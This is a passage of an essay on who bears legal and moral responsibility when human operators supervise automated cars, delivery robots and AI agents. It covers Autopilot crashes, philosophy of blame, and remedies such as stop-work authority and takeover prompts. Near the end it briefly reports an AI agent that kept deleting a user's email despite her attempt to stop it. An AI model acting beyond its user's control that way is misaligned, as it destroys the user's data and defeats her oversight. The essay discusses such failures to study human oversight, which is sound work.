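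She might have trouble using the doctrine, though. New York's highest court held in *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001) that a driver who slid down an icy hill could not rely on it, because he knew about the freezing weather and should have expected ice. Each time a driver switched on Autosteer, the lane-centring part of Autopilot, McGee's model of Tesla displayed a message to keep hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. A lawyer could argue that a driver who has read that message dozens of times should expect failures, as the New York driver should have expected ice.

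Inattention is a bigger obstacle to using the doctrine. McGee saw the Chevrolet too late, but the emergency was sudden to him only because he had been looking at the floor. The doctrine therefore helps an operator who was watching and made a poor choice much more than one who was not watching.

### Handing back control at the last second

Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before McGee's crash and showed a visual alert that gave no reason. The car was then traveling at 62 mph, about 150 feet from the Chevrolet. Figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that a driver busy with a visual task takes about 2 seconds on average to take over after a silent request in a level 2 car. McGee had almost no chance of responding in time, even if he had seen the alert.

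In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes at emergency scenes in which Autopilot had, on average, given up control less than a second before impact. Cases like these led people to suspect that the handbacks were meant to shift blame to the driver. If a company could then say that the human was driving, the handback would also shift liability. But a system may also switch off because it has detected a situation it can't handle, so the timing alone isn't evidence that the handback was meant to shift blame.

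At level 2, the driver is legally responsible throughout, so a late handback changes less than it seems to. It may still affect whether a crash is counted in the statistics or how a jury sees it. NHTSA's reporting rules limit the effect on the statistics by covering crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In Benavides, the jury heard about the whole journey and assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility despite the handback.

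At level 3 the worry is more serious, because the driver may have been allowed to look away. Germany requires the system to give her enough time before it hands over, and the car to record when control changed and whether the system requested the change. Under UN Regulation 157, which sets standards for level 3 lane-keeping systems, the car must generally wait at least 10 seconds after a request before it starts to bring itself to a stop, and it must deal with an imminent collision itself. In Britain, the driver's immunity would last through the transition period, so a request one second before a crash would not make her liable for what the car did in that second.

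These rules would expose an operator to liability if she reacted at once. Suppose a British user-in-charge receives a demand to take control, with several seconds to respond, but grabs the wheel in the first second and swerves into another car. By taking control early, she has given up the immunity she would have kept by waiting. A court should still consider how little time she had to understand the situation, but she would depend on its judgement, while a driver who waited would be protected by a clear rule. Ju and Kim had the same concern about the ten seconds after a request.

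### How much care the operator should take

Economists ask what division of liability would lead everyone to take worthwhile precautions. In a preliminary draft, Talley applies this approach to roads that automated cars share with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

He starts from a common economic account of negligence, in which a person must take a precaution if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs:

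(p₀ − p₁) × H > c

Here p₀ is the chance of an accident without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of the precaution. This test works for human drivers because a court can ask what they did in the moments before the crash. Talley argues that it makes little sense to ask whether software took due care at that moment, because its behaviour depends on decisions engineers made earlier. Courts should therefore examine the design, as they do in product liability cases.

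He finds that two liability rules can give both the company and the human good incentives. The company can be liable only if it was negligent, or it can be liable for any harm its product causes but pay less if the human was careless. Making the company pay in full even when the human was careless works badly, because people outside the automated car would then have too little reason to be careful.

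The humans in Talley's framework are mostly other people on the road. Someone who adopts an automated car gives up most of her ability to take precautions while it drives. An operator who can take over keeps some of that ability, so the same reasoning suggests that she should share liability with the company. If either one paid for everything, the other would have less financial reason to prevent accidents, whether by watching the system or by improving its design.

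The formula also suggests that her duty should depend on how much her watching reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching the road for a minute cuts the chance of a $5 million accident from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. The benefit is $1, so she should watch if the effort costs her 50 cents. If a better system makes both chances ten times smaller, the benefit falls to 10 cents and she may reasonably look away. Rules based on levels of automation instead change abruptly, requiring full attention at level 2 and much less at level 3.

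What carelessness costs an injured operator also depends on where she lives. Talley describes three ways in which US states treat injured people who were partly at fault. If an operator suffered $1 million of harm in her own crash and a jury found her 67% responsible, as it did McGee, she could recover:

| Rule | Examples of states | Amount she could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion to her fault | California, New York | $330,000 |
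| The same, but nothing if her share is above a cutoff of about 50% | Illinois, Massachusetts, Texas | Nothing |
| Nothing if she was at fault at all | Alabama, Maryland, Virginia | Nothing |

This assumes that the state applies the same rule to claims against manufacturers, which not all states do. With a 40% share of the fault, she would recover $600,000 in the first two groups of states and nothing in the last. A small change in how a jury sees her behaviour can therefore make a large difference to what she loses.

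Talley's favourable results depend on courts being able to check afterwards what precautions people took. Vehicle data helped investigators do this in Florida and Texas by showing speed and accelerator position. It is much less useful for judging a driver who kept her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel but did not realise the car was about to fail.

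## Does the operator deserve the blame?

The Florida jury put two-thirds of the responsibility for the crash on McGee, but a verdict doesn't show that a driver deserves blame, because courts also have to get victims paid. The experiments on Hank and Robyn don't show it either, because they measured only what people think, which may be wrong.

Moral responsibility usually has two conditions, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) divides the knowledge, or "epistemic", condition into four kinds of awareness. A person might have to be aware of the action, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it, and what she could do instead. At the roadworks, the driver would have to realise that she is leaving the car to steer, that it may hit the barrier and hurt someone, and that she could take the wheel.

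An operator who correctly believes that her system is failing can't excuse herself by saying that she had no proof. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman believes that he has arsenic, but he doesn't strictly know it, because he has no good reason to trust the chemist. He is just as much to blame as if he had known.

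### No time to act

A driver who has only half a second to avoid the barrier fails the control condition, so she doesn't deserve blame for the crash, even though she had a steering wheel. Blaming her anyway would be an example of the culpability gap that Beckers and colleagues describe.

Control comes in degrees, though. In Zhang and colleagues' review, drivers in highly urgent situations needed slightly more than two seconds on average to take over. A driver with three seconds therefore had some control, but a slower-than-average driver could do her best and still crash, and her slowness wouldn't be a moral failing.

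Suppose instead that the driver with half a second had already decided to let the car crash because she expected less blame that way. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that a person can be blameworthy even if she knows she has no alternative, as long as this knowledge doesn't affect her decision. If so, the driver might deserve blame for her decision even though steering would not have prevented the crash.

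### Not watching

Suppose a second driver is reading messages and looks up half a second before the crash. By then she has no more control than the first driver, but she did have control when she picked up the phone, and she could have foreseen the danger. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming her for the crash on the basis of that earlier choice. Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong she later does.

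Philosophers disagree about how much the driver must have foreseen to be blameworthy. Some think she must have realised that her choice could lead to this kind of accident, while others think she need only have realised that someone might get hurt. The second view seems better here, since hardly anyone who picks up a phone is thinking about old lane markings.

Tracing also leads to a regress. If the driver is to blame for the crash only because she is to blame for picking up the phone, she presumably had to know that picking it up was wrong. If she did it without thinking, a still earlier choice has to explain why she didn't think, and so on. Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy have argued that blame must therefore begin with someone who does what she consciously believes to be wrong at the time. Few drivers who glance at a phone believe at that moment that they are doing wrong, so on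 this view few would deserve blame.

Most philosophers find that conclusion too lenient. One reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that a belief can count even when a person isn't thinking about it. A driver who has seen dozens of messages telling her to be prepared to take over probably believes that reading is dangerous, and she can't escape blame just because the belief wasn't on her mind. William FitzPatrick thinks a person can even be to blame for her ignorance, if it comes from a fault such as laziness or overconfidence and she could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy objects that an overconfident person sees nothing wrong with her attitude, so she has no reason of her own to change it.

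Tracing blame to an earlier choice works less well for a driver whose mind wanders. She may not have made a wrong choice earlier, unless she knew she was too tired to drive.

Another objection is that automation itself causes inattention. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, argue that designers have a moral responsibility to consider how a system affects the person supervising it. They cite the engineer Donald Norman's view that automation is most dangerous when it works consistently most of the time, because people become complacent. Marketing can make this worse. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley recalled that a Tesla representative at first told her the car's automated systems were 100% reliable.

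This is a good defence for a driver whose attention fades after half an hour of uneventful motorway, which Bainbridge thought would happen to anyone. It is weaker for a driver who reaches for a phone, since boredom doesn't force anyone to read messages, and weaker still for McGee, after 23 strikeouts for inattention. A manufacturer can also be at fault for encouraging complacency, without reducing the driver's fault.

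The drivers who crashed on the test track are a harder case. The experimenters had told them that the car couldn't handle objects in the lane, so in a sense they knew. But almost all of them expected it to act anyway. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have changed their beliefs without their choosing it, which leaves little to blame them for.

### Holding back

The third operator watches from a remote desk as the delivery robot crosses the road and a van approaches. She thinks reversing the robot would be safer. But she expects to lose her job if someone gets hurt after she takes over, so she leaves the robot in control, and it causes an accident.

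She had control and knew what was happening. If she also believed that holding back was wrong, even Rosen, Zimmerman and Levy would say she deserves blame. Her only possible defence is that the blame she feared would have been unfair, because her employer would have punished her for a sensible decision that turned out badly.

The threat of punishment might completely excuse an operator who doesn't intervene, meaning that she acted wrongly but doesn't deserve blame. People can be morally required to make sacrifices, but perhaps not to ruin themselves because someone else has set up an unjust system of penalties. If a careful but unsuccessful rescue could send her to prison, few people in her position would attempt one. The law similarly excuses some crimes committed under threat of serious violence. This argument is strongest when the penalty is severe and the likely harm is small. It is much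 less convincing when the operator is protecting her job and a stranger could die.

A more modest claim is that the fear reduces her blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Jonathan Bennett's view that it is worse to contribute to a harm one could easily have avoided than to one that was difficult to avoid. Unfair penalties make it harder to do the right thing, so an operator who fails to act because she fears them deserves less blame than one who leaves the robot alone because she can't be bothered. She could still have acted, however, despite the penalties.

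One could also argue that she deserves more blame. Warren Quinn thought blame depends heavily on a person's motive and on the harm she expects. An operator who misjudges the danger may be trying her best, and one who is reading the news hasn't decided to let anyone get hurt. This operator has chosen to protect her own record rather than prevent a stranger's injury. Some philosophers think knowingly defying morality carries a special kind of guilt. She may also be counting on other people to believe she never saw the van.

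These last two arguments are compatible, because she can be more to blame than an operator who made an honest mistake and less to blame than one who held back for no reason. How much her fear reduces her blame should depend on what she stood to lose and how much danger she allowed.

In the earlier model of the robot, a self-protective operator held back at the start only to avoid the nuisance of a possible false alarm, which is hardly an excuse. Later she had much more to fear from taking over, but she had let the danger grow, so the blame for her later difficulty can be traced to her earlier choice to wait.

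### Doing harm and allowing it

The operator at the remote desk might say that the robot caused the harm, not her. Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, omission bias may sometimes be a sound moral judgement.

James Rachels used two stories to test whether killing is in itself worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse.

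Shelly Kagan replied that a difference can matter in some situations even if it doesn't matter in this one. Quinn thought Rachels had misunderstood the purpose of distinguishing between doing and allowing harm. He argued that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, but that the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. He compared this with the right to privacy. The police need less justification to enter a home than an ordinary citizen does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen.

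Quinn's view fits operators well. An operator would need a better reason to steer into a motorcyclist than to fail to steer away from a barrier. But an operator who lets a stranger get hurt to protect her record has no good reason, so saying that she only allowed the harm does little to excuse her.

The distinction may still affect when the operator should take over. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could turn it towards five others. Kamm thinks the bystander must not turn it, and that even someone who would turn a trolley to save five people at the cost of one should see this. If Kamm is right, a conscientious operator might reasonably want more than a slight gain in safety before she puts someone new in danger. Some of the reluctance that looks like self-protection could therefore be justified.

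An operator who fails to intervene may do more than allow the harm, though. Philippa Foot's original trolley story was about the driver, who she thought would *kill* the five if he failed to turn. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced him with a bystander, who would only let them die. A driver who switched on the lane-keeping and set the speed seems closer to Foot's driver, while a remote operator whose employer sent out the robot seems closer to the bystander.

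For Quinn, the operator's purpose matters too. If you are on a train and choose not to stop it for a person on the track because you want to reach your destination, he thinks you kill that person, because the train is acting as your agent. If you have some other reason and wouldn't mind someone else stopping the train, you only let the person die. By this test, a driver who lets her car speed towards a pedestrian because she is late would be killing him, while an operator who doesn't stop the robot because she is afraid, but would be relieved if a colleague did, would be letting the victim die.

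The operator's duty to supervise makes the difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it much less important. Foot argued that people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to help. That may excuse a passer-by who doesn't help, but the operator has accepted the job of stopping the robot when it becomes dangerous, and the people on the road depend on her. Her failure is more like a parent's failure to feed a child than like a stranger's. Bennett pointed out that failing to prevent a harm when you could have is very different from having nothing to do with it.

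Someone could argue that the duty removes the distinction. The operator is supposed to protect everyone the robot could hurt, including the pedestrian behind it, so she should choose whichever option is less likely to harm anyone. This argument is persuasive when both choices create small risks for people nobody can identify, but less so when taking over would almost certainly cause the robot to hit someone who was safe. A driver's duty to protect her passengers doesn't entitle her to run over a motorcyclist to save them.

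### The same choice, different outcomes

Suppose two remote operators each see a robot start to cross in front of a van, and each decides not to intervene, to avoid having to explain a false alarm. One van stops in time, but the other swerves and injures a cyclist.

Most people would probably blame the second operator more, but the only difference between them was luck. This objection relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle, that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors they control. The entry gives the example of two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. We might expect that driver to feel worse, but she doesn't seem to deserve a worse moral judgement. Thomas Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases in which we still judge people for things that depended partly on luck.

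Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck in how things turn out can affect how much blame someone deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman instead thinks that the consequences of a wrong decision add nothing to a person's blameworthiness, even if she foresaw them.

It may help to separate how much blame a person deserves from what she has to answer for. The second operator must answer for the cyclist's injury, and she may owe him an apology or compensation that the first operator owes nobody, even if she is no worse a person. But if the two are equally to blame, it is unfair that the first will probably hear nothing more about it. Almost all the experiments on blame also leave out operators like the first, because they asked people to judge operators only after something had gone wrong.

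### When nobody seems to be responsible

If the driver with half a second doesn't deserve blame, the engineers may not either, because they may have been unable to predict what the car would do, especially if its software learned from data. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to be responsible for what the machines do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a war crime that neither chose, and that blaming the machine would make no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

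One response is to design systems so that the gap doesn't arise. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", which Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. The car at the roadworks fails this condition because it keeps following the old lines after the reason to follow them has gone. A car can also respond well to immediate reasons, such as a pedestrian in the road, but ignore the driver's wider plan to get home safely and not just quickly.

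The second condition, also called tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. This is different from tracing blame to an earlier choice. A driver who wrongly believes her car will brake for an obstacle doesn't understand the car well enough, so naming her as the supervisor doesn't put it under meaningful human control.

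Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an agent answer her messages and arrange her meetings. The agent handles dozens of items an hour, so she can't check each one without losing the benefit of using it. Each decision to decline a meeting may look reasonable, but by the end of the week the agent may have turned away most of the students who needed her help.

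Anticipatory oversight is a proposal that the operator should do much of her supervising before the agent acts. She would set out what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must return control to her. Later she would read through what it did and revise these instructions. She should still step in when one of her conditions for returning control is met.

If a student misses out on supervision, the head of the group must answer for it by explaining and justifying how she set up the agent. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify what she did nor offer a good excuse. Baum and colleagues call this "strict" answerability because she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong.

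The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. Even if the head of the group couldn't have foreseen this particular harm, she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that kind. They conclude that too many people are answerable for such harms, rather than too few. The head of the group and the company that supplied the agent can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

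This only partly closes the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. It ensures that someone owes the student an explanation, but perhaps nobody deserves blame. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay. They also warn that written instructions and regular reviews can create an illusion of control if nobody takes them seriously.

Their account covers one person who sets the terms for her own agent. A remote operator's job is quite different, because her employer probably chose the robot, its route and how many robots she has to watch. She had few opportunities to take precautions, so if answerability depends on such opportunities, her employer should have far more to answer for than she does.

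### An operator who contributes nothing

Engineers have tried to measure how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between people and machines. For a simple alarm, their measure is

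causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is what the operator does and Y is what the machine indicates. H(X) is the entropy of her actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and H(X|Y) is how unpredictable they remain once you know what the machine indicated. Entropy is calculated as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each action. If she always does what the machine indicates, the result is 0. If she pays no attention to it, the result is 1. Suppose an alarm sounds half the time and she follows the machine's indication 90% of the time, whether or not it sounds. H(X) is then 1 and H(X|Y) is about 0.47, so her causal responsibility is 47%.

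Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates a tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a tank is empty when it still contains milk. Their figures imply roughly 3,900 of these alarms a month, only one of them false, so 99.975% of alarms are correct.

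The operator can remember whether a tank should be empty with about 90% accuracy. Even when he thinks an alarm is false, there is still a 99.775% chance that it is right. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750 because of the delay. If he doubts the alarm, the expected costs are:

- checking the tank: 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels
- flushing it: 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels

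A rational operator therefore always follows the alarm, and his causal responsibility is zero. Douer and colleagues then asked five people at the factory, including an operator, to judge three situations. The operator defended the worker's decision every time. The other four were less forgiving:

| What the worker did | Loss in shekels | What the other four thought |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a false alarm for a tank filled half an hour earlier | 10,000 | All held him fully or almost fully responsible |
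| Followed a false alarm for a tank filled some hours earlier | 2,000 | Three held him partly responsible, one fully |
| Doubted a correct alarm and checked the tank | 750 | Three held him responsible for the delay, though most thought he had acted correctly |

Douer and colleagues treat these answers as anecdotal because only five people gave them. But the worker could expect some criticism whether he trusted the alarm or checked it.

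His colleagues had a better argument in the first case than the zero suggests. A tank usually lasts about four hours, so an alarm half an hour after filling is very suspicious. By the factory's figures, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a false alarm is above about 13%, and here it was probably much higher. The shift supervisor had filled the tank and was away from the control room, so the worker may not have known it had been filled. The supervisor thought the worker should have called to ask. That seems reasonable for one odd alarm, but not for all 144 on an average day.

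The measure can't show whether an operator deserves blame for a particular event, because it describes the operator's average contribution over many events. Douer and Meyer designed it to help people compare systems before anything goes wrong. They contrast it with a measure for single events, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's action to make a difference. If an earlier warning from the car would have let the driver with half a second avoid the crash, N is 1 and her responsibility is one half. But that doesn't make her half to blame, because she had no control over the warning.

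A person can also deserve blame when her action makes no difference to the outcome. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an SS officer tortures a prisoner to death, but if he had stayed at home, a colleague would have done exactly the same. The fact that the colleague would have done it doesn't reduce the officer's guilt at all.

The ResQu measure also doesn't account for motives. An operator who departs from a good alarm at random scores higher for causal responsibility than one who sensibly follows it. An operator who never overrides her system because she fears blame scores zero, just like the worker who follows a reliable alarm. The worker doesn't deserve blame, because he had good reason to believe the alarm was right, but the operator deserves some because she could see that her system was wrong and it was her job to stop it.

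## What would make operators take over when they should?

An operator who leaves a failing system in control to protect her record may deserve blame, but blaming her does little to change what the next operator will do, because he faces the same penalties. Employers, lawmakers and engineers can change the conditions in which operators make this choice.

The remote operator whose delivery robot has started to cross a road as a van approaches might not take over, for several reasons. She may not have noticed the van. She may worry about explaining a false alarm, or expect more trouble if someone gets hurt after she takes over than if she does nothing. Reversing the robot over a delayed video link is also risky. The remedies address different parts of this problem, and some have much better evidence than others.

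| Remedy | What it changes for the remote operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for takeovers in good faith | Her penalty if a takeover ends in harm | A proposal |
| Stop-work authority | Whether she feels entitled to intervene | In use; interviews and field studies |
| Reporting without punishment | The trouble that a near miss or false alarm causes her | In use in aviation |
| Judging how she decided | How much bad luck adds to her penalty | Experiments on other kinds of decision |
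| Takeover prompts | Whether she notices, and whether she feels entitled to intervene | One small comparison |
| Fewer options | The chance that her takeover ends in harm | One experiment with a simulated drone |
| Automatic stops | Whether she has to decide at all | In use in some vehicles |

### Protecting operators who take over

In the earlier model, taking over made sense whenever it would bring the chance of harm below 50%, but the operator's expected penalties led her to do so only if the chance would fall below 25%. The table uses invented numbers again to show how that 25% limit changes with the penalties.

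| Change | Penalty for a missed intervention | Penalty for harm after a takeover | Nuisance of taking over | She takes over if the chance of harm would be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 5 | 25% |
| No trouble over false alarms | 60 | 100 | 0 | 30% |
| Equal penalties | 60 | 60 | 5 | 42% |
| Both of these changes | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| Strong protection for takeovers only | 60 | 30 | 0 | 100% (she always takes over) |
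| Hardly any penalty for either mistake | 6 | 6 | 5 | She never takes over |

The last two rows show how legal protection can backfire. If the law excuses bad takeovers but not missed interventions, the operator will take control even when the robot would do better alone. If it excuses almost everything, a minor nuisance is enough to keep her from taking over.

American "Good Samaritan" laws are a possible starting point for a law protecting operators who take over. They protect people who help in an emergency from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes, but they generally exclude people who already had a duty to help, as operators do. A law for operators would have to cover people on duty and define good faith, which is difficult because the robot's data can show when an operator took over but not why. An injured pedestrian would still need compensation, so the operator's employer or an insurer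 would have to pay.

The usual objection to protecting operators from liability is that people take less care when they aren't held responsible for their mistakes. Talley raised a similar problem about making one party pay for every accident. A law could partly avoid this problem by protecting the decision to take over but not the operator's conduct beforehand, so that someone who had been reading messages would still be liable. But the decision and the earlier conduct are hard to separate when a takeover goes badly because the operator had only just looked up.

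### Permission to stop

Many dangerous industries have a policy called stop-work authority, which allows any worker to halt a job that seems unsafe. Most of these jobs are not automated, but the worker faces a similar choice between stepping in and letting the work continue.

On 6 August 2012, a pipe was leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Workers removed insulation from the pipe while the unit kept running, and the pipe later ruptured and caused a fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that some people there were uncomfortable and recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used the authority Chevron's policy gave them to stop the job. One employee gave an opinion and then left the decision to the head operator. Another asked whether they should stop and reconsider, and a manager replied that it was an emergency.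 Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee stopped arguing, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

Here someone involved in a real accident gives expected criticism as a reason for not intervening. But this is one person's explanation, given after a fire, and they had already spoken up and been refused.

Workers at the same refinery had stopped jobs over smaller matters, such as missing protective equipment or bad weather. The Board thinks the authority to stop work works less well when using it means shutting down a unit, because one person has to oppose a group during an emergency.

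The Board also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, and they doubted that they could stop the work. A remote operator doesn't have to confront anyone when she stops a robot, so these worries should affect her less. But according to *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, workers may also hold back because they aren't sure they have the authority, or because they assume that colleagues who aren't reacting know something they don't. Those reasons could apply to a remote operator too.

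Fear of the employer also matters, and a written policy does little for operators who expect to lose their jobs if they intervene. Safety+Health mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. In *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives*, workers said they kept quiet about hazards because they expected to lose their jobs or get no further work, and they knew that others were waiting to replace them.

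Stop-work authority can even add to an operator's blame, as can a manual override that nobody has time to use. After a 1999 fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, managers said that the workers had had the authority to stop the job and should have used it.

### When stopping is routine

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, describe a water company where workers often stopped work. Havinga spent three months there and went out with six repair crews. Workers who drove out alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. They called the scheduling office, explained what the job needed, and left. Nobody asked them to justify the decision, and they hardly thought of it as a safety decision.

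Formal procedures had much less effect. Havinga saw only one case in which a checklist requirement led a crew to stop, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. Crews ignored other requirements they considered impossible to meet, because the next crew would have had the same problem.

These crews also provide some evidence on whether protection makes people careless. They could have handed over almost any awkward job, but they sometimes carried on in uncomfortable conditions because they wanted to restore a customer's water. New workers discussed among themselves which jobs they should have handed over. But a researcher was riding with the crews, and most of their reasons for stopping concerned tools, staffing or time, not danger.

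Stopping was easy because someone else could finish the work. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) similarly concluded, from ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, that whether people stopped depended on their circumstances as well as their willingness. A robot company could copy the water company by letting an operator pass a doubtful crossing to a colleague without giving a reason. The operator would have to do this before the robot left the kerb, because an oncoming van, unlike most leaking pipes, leaves no time for someone else to take over.

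The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* sets out a recommendation to strengthen this authority by giving California refinery workers a legal right to stop work until the employer resolves the problem or the regulator steps in. At Richmond, that would have made it harder for a manager to dismiss the question. The Board would rather not depend on individual courage at all, so it also recommends that companies decide in advance what conditions require a shutdown. People in an emergency would then only have to check whether those conditions exist. Chevron has since written such a procedure for leaks.

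A robot company could similarly tell its operators to take over whenever the robot is in the road and an approaching vehicle hasn't slowed by the time it is a certain distance away. An operator who followed the rule would have a good defence if the takeover went badly. Her defence would be weaker if she took over in a situation the rule didn't mention, so the rule could make her more hesitant to take over during unusual failures.

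### Reporting without punishment

Aviation has a way to make it less risky to admit a mistake. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts reports of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots, agrees not to use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

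Those exclusions partly address the worry about carelessness, but they also limit how much a similar system could help the remote operator. If she reversed the robot into a pedestrian, that would be an accident, and she would face the same penalty as before. The system would mainly help her after a false alarm or a narrow escape. In the model, the nuisance of dealing with those events keeps her from acting when the robot first starts to cross, when a takeover is safest.

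A reporting system would also tell an operator's employer about successful rescues, which leave no crash to investigate. But people choose whether to send a report, so the number of reports can't show how often rescues happen, and a high number wouldn't show that the reporting system had made anyone quicker to take over.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

An employer could also review how an operator made her decision and pay less attention to how it turned out. Psychologists call this "process accountability", as opposed to "outcome accountability". In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to justify how they decide than when they expect to answer for the result.

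However, three later studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved people's judgements in relatively simple tasks but not in more complex ones.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine laboratory experiments. Overall, people performed about equally well under outcome and process accountability. They did better under process accountability in the three experiments with simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, but better under outcome accountability in the six with complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations.

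These averages are not very reliable. Results varied widely between experiments, even within each group. The review gives a total of 1,080 participants, but the numbers in its table add up to 1,362, apparently because it lists the same data from 422 people for two different experiments.

The review counts a task as complex if it involves many actions, careful timing or adapting to changes. Taking over a robot in front of a van requires at least the last two, so outcome accountability might be better for operators, though none of the experiments involved taking control of a machine. They used tasks such as forecasting, choosing job applicants and negotiating a contract. Most earlier studies also used stable tasks in which luck played little part, according to *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), whereas luck can determine whether the van stops in time.

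The experiments also measured how well people performed, but the main reason to judge the remote operator by her process would be to stop her expecting a heavier penalty for a sensible takeover that ends badly. Testing whether this works would require an experiment that compares how often people take over under each kind of accountability, when harm could follow whether or not they do.

Process accountability has its own side effects. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a book chapter on management, says that this kind of accountability gives managers more control over decisions but leaves less room for innovation. An operator might likewise learn to follow a checklist and record that she did, even when the situation called for something else. Reviewers may also find it hard to ignore that someone was hurt. An employer could show them the video only up to the moment of her decision,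 so that they judge it without knowing what happened next.

### Telling the operator when to step in

Kawai and colleagues added prompts to their listening system because the operators in their pilot experiments had been so reluctant to take over. The system prompted the operator at simple signs of trouble, such as more than four seconds of silence, two very short replies in a row from the speaker, or three stock phrases in a row from the animated character.

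An experiment tested whether prompting operators to take over improved the conversations. Twenty students talked to the character with prompted takeovers, 20 to a fully automatic version, and 20 to a person who spoke through the character throughout. The students rated the prompted version higher than the automatic one for empathy and interest. Differences in naturalness, satisfaction and timing were small enough to be due to chance. In the pilot experiments, where operators took over without prompts, users had rated the system no better than the automatic one.

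The operator achieved this while speaking for an average of 18.5 seconds per eight-minute conversation. Of the 16 students who experienced a takeover, 12 thought the takeovers had improved the conversation and 3 disagreed. Ratings did not rise with the number of takeovers, so if the takeovers helped, it was probably because they were well timed. The students also knew that a person was listening, which could have made the character seem more interested in them.

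Operators could take over only when prompted, so the experiment can't show what happens when they have come to rely on a system that fails to notice a problem.

A message that a vehicle was approaching and not slowing down would draw the remote operator's attention to the van and give her a reason to offer if anyone questioned the takeover. Ignoring the message would look bad afterwards, so it should also make doing nothing riskier for her. But an operator who saw trouble without a prompt could use the lack of one as an excuse to wait, as a British user-in-charge might before a transition demand. And some failures, like the one at the roadworks, would never trigger a prompt.

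A prompt is also useless if the controls don't respond, as the Meta director found when her agent kept deleting her email. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 AI agent systems and proposed that regulators could require controls for interrupting an agent and taking over its task. They point out that designers must also decide what happens to an action already under way and how a user can undo recent ones. They haven't tested whether such rules would lead people to intervene more often or more successfully.

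### Giving the operator fewer options

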